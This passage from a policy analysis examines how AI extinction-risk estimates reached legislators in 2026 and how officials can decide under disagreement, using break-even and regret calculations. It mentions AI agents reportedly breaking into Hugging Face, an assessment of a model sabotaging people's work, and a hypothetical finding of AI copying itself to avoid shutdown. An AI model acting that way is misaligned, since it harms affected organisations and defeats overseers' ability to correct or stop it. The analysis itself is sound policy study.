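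There is also some evidence that officials can use a separate confidence rating. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser (2018) divide confidence into how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. In their experiments, each affected national security professionals' judgements about risky decisions differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction forecasts rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable opinions about them differ widely. A single label such as "low confidence" would not show which of the three is the problem, so it is better to describe each in a sentence.

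None of these experiments tested very small chances of extinction, where the format may matter most. titotal reports that the same change of question format that lowered the public's estimates of human extinction also lowered their median estimate of extinction from AI, from 2% to one in 30 million. Those people were giving estimates, not reading them, but a format that changes answers by a factor of 600,000 could also change how readers understand a report.

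A report to a legislature should begin with each group's median estimate and the range containing the middle half of its estimates, written as percentages and as "1 in X". It should then describe the evidence for and against a catastrophe, and what nobody knows yet. If a cost-benefit calculation needs a single probability, the report can add a pooled figure with the formula and weights used to produce it.

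## What happened when these numbers reached governments?

Officials rarely receive estimates of AI risk that include ranges and reasons. The figure that caused the most alarm in Washington in 2026 came from one sentence in a post on X, and many people who repeated it left something out.

An estimate like this can draw legislators' attention to AI risk, leading them to make speeches and hold hearings. It can also change the content of a rule, for example if a regulator requires audits that a lower estimate would not have justified. The effect on attention is fairly easy to document, but to show an effect on a rule, we would need evidence that officials would have written it differently if the estimate had been 1% or 30%.

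### The 10% post

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing what other people think is possible, and he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger replied the same day that Coxon was right, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

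Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* gives the fullest version of the reply. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe. He considered the risk from present models low and cited the company's latest Risk Report, which also rates it low. He was worried about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems start to improve themselves. His estimate therefore concerned systems that nobody has built, and he didn't explain in the post why the figure was 10% rather than 3% or 30%.

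### What the retellings lost

Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). News outlets carried Hubinger's figure along with the post. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026), quoted the 10% but not the sentence about present models. That sentence matters to a legislator because a danger from products already on sale might call for inspections and recalls, whereas a danger from future systems calls for rules about what companies may train next.

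Other outlets changed the attribution, timeframe or wording of the claims. The Chinese news site 观察者网 attributed the 10% to Coxon in *美研究员发出“末日警告”，特朗普：一点不担心* (2026). The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) changed Coxon's "by the end of the decade", about four years away, to "within a decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, as writing that developers believe AI could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)". Two days later, Solender's report on the reaction in Congress mentioned extinction but left out the words in parentheses. It also left out that Marks was writing in a personal capacity, which Fortune (2026) had mentioned.

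Scribner made the warning vaguer instead of more frightening, writing that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, which could mean one in a million or one in ten. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* presented the estimate as a threat. The complaint behind that title is serious, because Hubinger's employer is building the technology he fears, but a government would respond differently to a threat than to a forecast.

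Some coverage also left out how weak the basis for such numbers is. Scribner reported Hinton's remark that such figures are guesses along with his range of 10% to 20%. An Axios article about the wider debate used the range to show that Hubinger's view was nothing new, but didn't include the remark. It also cited Elon Musk's figure of up to 20% and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The four people's figures describe different outcomes, and the four aren't independent sources, so the figures are weaker evidence of expert agreement than they appear.

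### What Washington did

Members of Congress reacted within two days. Senator Mark Kelly said that Washington needed to "wake up", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. Solender reports that Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems, and that Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. House leaders showed little urgency, with only four working days left before the November election. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility.

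Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had organised a private briefing for senators of both parties. The planned speakers were Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, with nobody from the big AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reports that Sanders wanted senators to discuss a "recent incident". This was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Cotra had investigated. The stated reason for the briefing was therefore this incident rather than an estimate of the probability of harm. The briefing went ahead, and Tegmark said afterwards that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, according to Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. Because the briefing was private, outsiders can't tell whether Hinton warned the senators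 that his figure was a guess.

On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The ban would be permanent, and the agency would be a Cabinet-level department (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

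The executive branch dismissed the warnings. President Trump had no concerns about extinction, according to a later version of the Reuters story, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). His priority was to stay ahead of China (Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026)). Within days he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears (CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026)) and called the fear of imminent extinction a "hoax" (Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026)).

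Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the fears as a "doom loop" that had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) shows that he was answering Coxon's post, not Hubinger's estimate. The only percentage he mentioned came from a fear that AI would put 40% of Americans out of work. He argued that markets, and cooperation between companies and the government, could reduce the harms, but he gave no probability of his own. Neither man was neutral. Michael had led the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Hubinger was an employee of a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

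### Did the 10% itself matter?

Hubinger's post almost certainly helped draw attention. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-related departure or mass statement from leading AI companies since 2023. In July, more than 1,100 employees had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but the letter had less effect than the resignation. Fortune names Hubinger's public support as one thing that made Coxon's case different.

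But a senior employee's support might have drawn much the same reaction from Congress if Hubinger had written 3% or given no figure. None of the lawmakers quoted by Solender or Reuters mentioned 10%. Solender's article doesn't include the figure, and quotes Hubinger only as saying that AI could kill all humans.

There is less evidence that the number influenced any rules, and in several cases the dates show that it couldn't have. Senate Majority Leader John Thune told Reuters in July that a bill he was writing with Senator Amy Klobuchar would address "catastrophic risks". Six House members proposed mandatory independent audits the same month. California enacted a law on AI auditors the day after Coxon's post, so the legislature must have settled the text before the post.

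Sanders's bill is a better candidate, because it came afterwards and targets the technology that Hubinger fears. But the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, had already organised a public call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. A permanent ban also would not obviously change if the estimate were 5% or 20%. The Hugging Face break-in explains at least as much of the response as the 10% estimate does. It prompted Sanders's briefing and a formal inquiry from Senator Josh Hawley, and legislators could ask OpenAI what had happened without relying on a forecast.

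### New York asks the companies for a number

On 5 October, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI, its first for all 51 members since 2022. Coxon testified that "on the current path" humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who testified under subpoena, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*).

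The headlines on that article and on Stan (2026), *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, included Coxon's probability but left out the condition, which both articles quoted in full. The Associated Press report, Izaguirre (2026), *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, left out Turner's figure. Coxon's "more likely than not" applies to loss of control, and extinction is only a possible result of that, so his testimony doesn't give a probability of extinction.

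Leaving out the condition may also exaggerate how much Coxon disagrees with Turner. Suppose Turner thinks there is an even chance that governments and companies will change course and remove the danger, and a two-thirds chance of a takeover if they don't. His overall estimate of a takeover would be one in three, but his estimate for the current path would be two in three, which is also "more likely than not".

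The table shows the main figures that a legislator could have met in press reports during those four weeks.

| Person | Probability | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | None reported | None reported |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | None reported |
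| Coxon | Over 50% | Humanity loses control of AI | None reported | Current path |
| Turner | About 33% | AI takeover | None reported | None reported |

Only one row has a deadline, so nobody could put these estimates on the same footing without asking the speakers what they meant.

The Speaker of the council, Julie Menin, then asked the companies to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave no figure, although Anthropic's chief executive had given one to the press. SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said "I don't know", and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. She said companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at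 best".

Menin didn't specify an event or a deadline in her question, so she would have learned very little from an answer of 10%. Dwyer was also right that a company doesn't need to choose between 1% and 20% if both are far too high. But making an "extremely strong case" for control means claiming that the remaining risk is small, so a company that can't say how small hasn't shown that it meets the standard Dwyer described.

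Menin had called the hearing to consider an existing package of ten bills, so the testimony could affect only amendments and votes. According to Izaguirre, the proposals would make companies disclose information about their AI tools, require third-party approval for AI systems in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines when companies break the law. A council member could support any of these without choosing between the estimates of one in three and one in ten, although a higher estimate might make the member more willing to vote for them.

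### How half of 162 people became half of all researchers

A different 10% estimate had been circulating in US politics since 2023. It was the median answer in the 2022 AI Impacts survey to the version of the extinction question that mentioned loss of control. That version went to a random subset of respondents, and 162 people answered it. The full survey had 738 respondents, about 17% of the researchers invited.

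In March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin cited the result in an essay for *The New York Times*. They wrote that the survey had questioned more than 700 researchers, and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI. In a talk that month called *The A.I. Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin shortened this to half of AI researchers believing that there is at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. This version attributed the views of about 81 people to half of all AI researchers, and left out the possibility that humanity survives but is disempowered. In a fact check that April, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traced the claim to the 162 respondents.

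The essay's version was less wrong than this suggests. On a separate survey question about the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, 48% of those who answered put it at 10% or more. So it would have been fair to write that nearly half of the respondents saw at least a 10% risk of such an outcome. The claim about AI researchers in general is harder to defend, because about five in six of those invited never replied.

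The survey became a standard reference in arguments about AI, and it probably helped make extinction a respectable subject in Washington. In December 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held a closed forum on long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". But the main measures of 2023 and 2024 relied on quantities other than the probability of extinction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's bill SB 1047 applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and was meant to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

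SB 53, which he signed a year later, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Legislators had to quantify the harm and the scale of the model, but they described the likelihood in words, so a survey estimate that rose from 5% to 10% would not change any of the thresholds.

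### Disagreement in the International AI Safety Report

Governments also commission summaries of expert opinion. The largest is the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written with help from more than 100 experts. It gives no combined probability of catastrophe. The 2025 edition reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. The 2026 edition also reports disagreement about the likelihood without settling it.

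This avoids the false precision of a single figure and keeps readers from mistaking one camp's view for a consensus. But it leaves out how many experts belong to each camp and what they mean by "modest".

Journalists can still simplify a report that has no headline number. Scribner's account of the 2026 edition mentions only the finding about today's systems and omits the disagreement about later systems, which was the subject of Hubinger's post.

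The report gives officials a common account of the evidence that they can cite without endorsing anyone's p(doom). It deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so it would be unfair to expect a particular law to follow from it. Its influence is harder to trace than a viral post's, because officials seldom announce that a long report has changed their minds.

### What the EU code asks companies to estimate

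The European Union called for global rules on AI in the week of Hubinger's post (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Its own AI Act already required estimates of risk, which the Act defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies with the most advanced models can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

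Under the code's chapter on safety and security, companies have to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each serious risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. A company can give a score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages with a range of damages in euros. The estimate doesn't have to be in a form that officials can combine with anyone else's. If one company writes "unlikely" and another writes "2% to 5%", the regulator must ask the first what it meant before comparing the two estimates.

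The code also asks for forecasts. Each company must define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and say what safeguards each tier would require. It must then estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The code explicitly allows companies to draw on combined forecasts, surveys and estimates produced jointly with other developers.

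Of these cases, this one comes closest to giving forecasts a defined role in a rule. Unlike an estimate of extinction risk, such a forecast can be checked within a year or two, and officials can plan inspections around it. Suppose a company gives a 70% chance that it will cross its next biological tier by the following June. If it hasn't done so by then, and the same happens with several similar forecasts, the regulator will learn that the company expects progress too soon.

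These forecasts have weaknesses, though. If a company writes "between 2027 and 2029" without saying how confident it is, the regulator can't score the forecast. Each company also defines its own tiers and decides when to train its next model, so it has some control over whether its forecast comes true. Outsiders may never be able to check the forecasts, because companies send the full documents to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to manage the risk. The 10% figure did not influence the code, which predates the September warnings by more than a year and sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

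### Government forecasting programmes

The British and American governments have both collected probabilities from their own staff. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's intelligence assessment staff launched an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020. *The Economist* reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. The questions were mostly about international affairs. These figures show that officials were willing to make forecasts, but not whether any minister acted differently because of one.

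The British government's best-known statement on extreme AI risk, which didn't use a crowd estimate, came from a paper its Office for Science prepared for the 2023 summit on AI safety. The office wrote that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts thought this very unlikely. Ministers founded a safety institute and didn't pass a law. They could justify the institute by citing the conclusion that the threat couldn't be ruled out, and justify not legislating by citing the experts' view.

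IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded the forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015 that identified the first superforecasters. Intelligence analysts also had an internal prediction market, which ran for about ten years until 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz later interviewed officials to find out why it had so little influence. They attribute this largely to bureaucratic obstacles rather than a lack of accuracy. Analysts and their managers had little reason to include the market's probabilities in the written assessments that policymakers read.

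This result gives little reason to hope that a better formula will make officials use forecasts. The American agencies had well-tested methods, questions that resolved within months and a guaranteed audience, yet officials still seldom used the numbers in decisions. For AI, it is probably better to start with a decision that someone has to make, such as whether to delay a model's release, and ask for the forecast that person needs. The EU code does this better than an open forecasting platform because it connects each forecast to a tier with its own safeguards.

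### How AI companies state likelihood

AI companies' risk reports rarely contain a probability of catastrophe. In 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that later contribute to a disaster. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". OpenAI sorts models by capability and requires stronger safeguards for those at its "High" and "Critical" levels. When it released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it treated the system as "High" for biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm. Google DeepMind also sets capability thresholds and looks for early warnings that a model is approaching one.

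Capability levels keep a decision about safeguards close to what the company has measured. A company can test whether a model gives useful instructions for growing a virus, but not how many people will try to use them. The drawback, as with verbal ratings under the EU code, is that a regulator can't compare one company's "very low" with another's without asking what each means.

The reports also assess one model at a time, or the models a company has at one moment, while Hubinger was estimating the total risk from everything companies will build over ten years. He could therefore cite a report of low risk and give more than 10% in the same post. Even risks that sound negligible can add up to a figure like his. If companies release five major models a year, and each has an independent 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰,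 or about 9.5%. A regulator could read fifty separate reports that each describe the risk as "very low" and still have to work out the total.

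## When does the disagreement change the decision?

If one group puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%, the same law may be a good idea on both estimates, on neither, or only on the higher one, depending on what the law costs and how much of the risk it removes.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A measure that costs *C* removes a share *r* of the probability, so it reduces the expected loss by *p* × *r* × *L*. The measure is worth taking if this saving is greater than *C*, which means that *p* must be greater than

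*C*/(*r* × *L*).

This is the break-even probability. An official can calculate it without forecasting the catastrophe, then check which forecasts are above it.

All the figures in the table are invented except the four estimates. The loss is $10 trillion and each measure cuts its probability by a tenth, so the saving is $1 trillion multiplied by the original probability. The official considers each measure on its own.

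| Cost | Break-even probability | Sceptics, 0.1% | Logarithmic pool, 1.8% | Linear pool, 12.6% | Concerned group, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.05% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $5 billion | 0.5% | No | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $50 billion | 5% | No | No | Worth it | Worth it |
| $300 billion | 30% | No | No | No | No |

The disagreement between the two groups changes the decision only for measures that cost between $1 billion and $250 billion. A government can therefore adopt the $0.5 billion measure, which might be an auditing scheme, without deciding which group is right. The choice of pooling formula matters only for measures that cost between $18 billion and $126 billion, such as the $50 billion measure, which might be a licensing law.

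*Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues that the bar for taking extreme AI risk seriously is rightly low, and criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing such concerns as fearmongering. The table supports a low bar for cheap measures. But the bar rises in proportion to a measure's cost, so an argument for funding audits does not by itself justify licensing.

The share *r* matters as much as the probability. If licensing removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, its break-even probability would be 50%. People who disagree about *p* may also disagree about *r*. Suppose a concerned forecaster thinks AI is so hard to control that licensing would remove only 2% of a 25% risk, while a sceptic thinks it would remove 30% of a 0.1% risk. The concerned forecaster's figures give a saving of $50 billion and the sceptic's give $3 billion, for an average of $26.5 billion. Multiplying their average probability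 by their average share overstates the saving, at about $200 billion. An official should therefore ask each forecaster for the probability with and without the measure, and average the differences.

American agencies already use break-even analysis when they can't quantify a rule's benefits. Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends it in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). *Breaking Bad?* (Farber, 2014) replies that officials who can't estimate a risk may be no better at setting upper and lower limits for it. Officials may also ask only whether the risk is probably below the break-even point. If an official thinks there is a 70% chance that 0.1% is right and a 30% chance that 25% is right, the risk is probably far below the 5% break-even point. But her average estimate is 7.6%, so she should support licensing.

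Farber also warns that the method encourages pass-or-fail thinking. The US Justice Department's proposed standards against prison rape passed their break-even test so easily that commenters asked for stricter ones, and the department refused. If a $0.5 billion auditing scheme passes, an official should also consider a stronger version, comparing the extra cost with the extra risk it removes.

### What the formula leaves out

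US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so a loss of $10 trillion equals about a million deaths, far fewer than human extinction would cause. At the same rate, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The break-even probability for licensing would then fall from 5% to about 0.015%, and even the sceptics' estimate would support licensing. Farber explains that these values should be used with care because they come from the extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs. We can't infer from this pay how much people would pay to avoid certain death, let alone human extinction.

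*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the $10 million figure and gives no weight to future generations. If the risk of extinction is 1% over about a decade, the best policy in the model is for the United States to spend 15.8% of its GDP every year on reducing the risk. If the risk is 0.1%, the best policy is to spend nothing, because Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

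The disagreement therefore matters a great deal for a national budget. At a constant yearly rate, the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is less than 0.02% per decade, and the concerned group's 20% is about 2.8% per decade. In Jones's main model, the lower rate justifies no spending and the higher rate justifies spending more than a fifth of GDP. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption each year even if the probability is 1%. But this assumes that the money removes the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do.

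Counting future generations would raise these amounts further. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on the value of all future people, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

Officials who can't agree on a price for the loss can instead calculate how large it must be to justify the law. The $50 billion law is worthwhile if the loss exceeds $2 trillion at a 25% risk, or $500 trillion at a 0.1% risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a similar calculation for scientific progress, which improves health but may also bring a risk of extinction. With superforecasters' estimates of that risk, a year of science does more harm than good only if humanity's long-term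 future is worth at least 19,000 years of life for today's population. With experts' estimates, as little as 95 years would be enough.

A measure can also delay useful products or create new dangers. If *B* is the value of the benefits people forgo and *a* is the probability of catastrophe that the measure adds, the break-even probability becomes

(*C* + *B* + *aL*)/(*rL*).

If licensing delayed medical advances worth $100 billion, its break-even probability would rise from 5% to 15%, and neither pooled figure would be high enough to justify it. If licensing also gave careless foreign developers an advantage, and so added half a percentage point of risk, the break-even probability would be 20%. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a treaty to halt frontier AI. Refusing to sign could end in extinction,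 but a country that signs could lose economic and medical benefits and fall behind countries that don't.

In Jones's model, relatively large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post, extends the model by adding the option of pausing to work on safety and by allowing the economy to grow without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risks, because avoiding those risks now may only postpone the benefits.

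The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a government can often wait. Delaying a law or the release of a technology keeps the option of going ahead later. Only some mistakes can be undone. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, even if some of the companies it drove away don't return, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Jones cites research showing that it can be best to adopt a new technology later when its harm would be irreversible.

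### Choosing without an agreed probability

Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) says that decision science has no agreed method for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can quantify with confidence. One approach is to calculate expected value with a pooled estimate anyway. Another is minimax regret, in which an official works out how much worse each option could turn out than the best available one, then picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

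The table applies both rules to the invented licensing law. The first four columns of figures show the cost of the law plus the expected loss from catastrophe, in billions of dollars.

| Option | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 25% | Pooled figure of 1.8% | Pooled figure of 12.6% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 2,500 | 180 | 1,260 | 200 |
| License | 59 | 2,300 | 212 | 1,184 | 49 |

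Doing nothing costs $200 billion more than licensing if the risk is 25%, but licensing costs $49 billion more than doing nothing if the risk is 0.1%. Licensing is therefore the minimax regret choice. The option with the higher expected value is licensing under the linear pool but doing nothing under the logarithmic pool.

The main objection to expected value is that whoever picks the pooling formula determines the decision, as the table shows. Defenders of expected value can reply that others can at least inspect that choice, and that every forecaster's estimate gets some weight.

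Using minimax regret still amounts to choosing a probability. With two options like these, it always gives the same answer as expected value at the midpoint of the range, here 12.55%. Only the highest and lowest estimates affect the result. If the official extended the range to include Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the midpoint would be 50% and the rule would support a law costing almost $500 billion. So she would first have to decide whose estimates are credible, which is the argument she was trying to avoid. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) says that a related rule, which considers only the worst case, often gives recommendations that are too conservative.

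Robust decision making starts with a plan instead of a forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues at RAND, 2013) describes the steps. Analysts run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions that make it fail, and look for changes that would help it succeed under more of them. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

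Congress had such an analysis in 2007, when it was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without it, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. If Congress covered almost any share above zero, the guarantee saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed the guarantee without having to agree on the probability of an attack.

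The invented licensing law can be analysed the same way by hand. It is worthwhile only if *p* × *r*, the risk multiplied by the share of it that licensing removes, is above 0.5%. On the concerned group's estimate, the law is not worthwhile if it removes less than 2% of the risk, and on the sceptics' estimate it is not worthwhile even if it removes all of it. An official who learns this might spend less time on p(doom) and more on finding out whether licensing works.

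With robust decision making, somebody still has to choose the range of assumptions and define failure. If analysts include many futures in which AI is harmless, an expensive law will fail in most of them. The method may also leave several acceptable plans and no way to choose between them, though this matters less when the plans begin with the same cheap steps.

### Which answer would change the decision?

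Information has practical value only if it could change what someone does. Suppose an official gives a 10% chance that the concerned group's estimate of 25% is right and a 90% chance that the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% is. Her combined estimate is 2.6%, so she wouldn't pay $50 billion for licensing. Researchers can finish a test for dangerous AI capabilities within a year. She expects a positive result 80% of the time if the concerned group is right, and 10% of the time if the sceptics are.

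The test has a 17% chance of a positive result, which would raise her estimate to 11.8% and give licensing a net benefit of $68 billion. After a negative result she would do nothing, as she would without the test. The test is therefore worth 17% of $68 billion, or about $11.6 billion. If starting later made licensing a tenth less effective, the test would still be worth $9.6 billion.

The same test is worth nothing for deciding on the $0.5 billion auditing scheme, because even a negative result would leave her estimate at 0.7%, well above the break-even probability of 0.05%. She should start the audits without waiting for the result. *Improving judgments of existential risk* says that even modest gains in information over one to five years would have massive expected value, which could be right, but only for decisions that the information might change.

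The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), it interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Participants then gave the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, *p*, the probability of an event such as a failed safety test, *c*, and their new estimates if the event did or didn't happen, *q*₁ and *q*₀. The value of the question is

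*c* × *D*(*q*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*q*₀, *p*),

where *D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) measures how far the estimate moves. A shocking event scores poorly if it is very unlikely to happen.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms. The best question for both groups was whether AI systems would block large numbers of people from things like their money, voting or the internet. On average, superforecasters said that if this happened, they would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 13.4, and experts said 1.9. But only eight superforecasters and five experts answered, and one person's strong opinion raised the question's score, so the ranking is tentative. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public.

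The formula measures how much an answer changes beliefs, not whether it improves decisions. The superforecasters' average estimate was 0.25%, and multiplying it by 13.4 gives about 3.4%. The experts' average was 16.8%, which would rise to about 32%. If these were estimates of the invented catastrophe, the answer wouldn't change either group's view of the $50 billion law, because the superforecasters would still be below the 5% threshold and the experts are already above it.

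Two groups can also come to agree on a measure while still disagreeing widely about the risk. A finding that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down would raise the sceptics' estimate only to about 1%, leaving the groups apart by a factor of twenty or more. But that estimate would exceed the 0.5% break-even probability for a $5 billion measure, so the sceptics would join the concerned group in supporting it. A government should choose questions whose answers could move people across a break-even point.

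### Commitments tied to triggers

A government can agree in advance what it will do if a particular result appears. For example, it could commit to adopting the $5 billion measure if an independent tester finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics think there is about a 1% chance of this finding, so they put the commitment's expected cost at only about $50 million, and they would want the measure if the finding came. The concerned group would rather start now but would still prefer the commitment to nothing.

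The $50 billion law would need a much stronger trigger. To raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 5%, the evidence would have to be more than fifty times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A single test result would rarely be that convincing, so the trigger might need to combine several tests with a serious real-world incident.

RAND's work for a Southern California water agency suggests how useful such commitments can be. The agency's 25-year plan missed its cost goal in nearly 120 of 200 possible futures. Lempert and colleagues kept the same early steps but added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand passed a set threshold. This cut the failures to about 30. Water shortages usually develop slowly, though, and the agency could measure them.

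AI may leave less time to respond. If the length of software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold while a government spends two years drafting rules. The government should therefore write the rules before anyone meets the trigger, and set the trigger well below the dangerous level.

The surveys on biological risk suggest that forecasters may also fail to react to evidence the way they said they would. An automatic trigger would apply even if the result turned out to matter less than people expected, so a commitment should include a date for reviewing whether the trigger still indicates danger.

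### Why a lab and a government can reach different answers

A lab and a government can agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still reasonably choose differently, because they would lose different amounts. Suppose a delay costs a lab $50 billion in profits and removes 10% of the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the lab is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can't lose more than that. The delay is therefore worth it to them only if the probability of catastrophe is above 50%, while for the public the threshold is 5%. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research, because the labs' decisions affect so many other people. The gap is smaller for extinction, because the shareholders would die too.

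A lab that delays alone may also remove very little risk, because a rival can release a similar model a month later. That gives labs a reason to want a rule that binds all of them, and it shouldn't stop a government from making one. Governments face the same problem with other countries, so the treaty described earlier would need several countries to sign.

When several labs can each release a dangerous model, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. If five labs judge the model's safety independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* compares this problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize most. Sensible bidders bid less to allow for this. Similarly, a lab about to release something that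 its rivals have held back should suspect that its estimate of the risk is too low.

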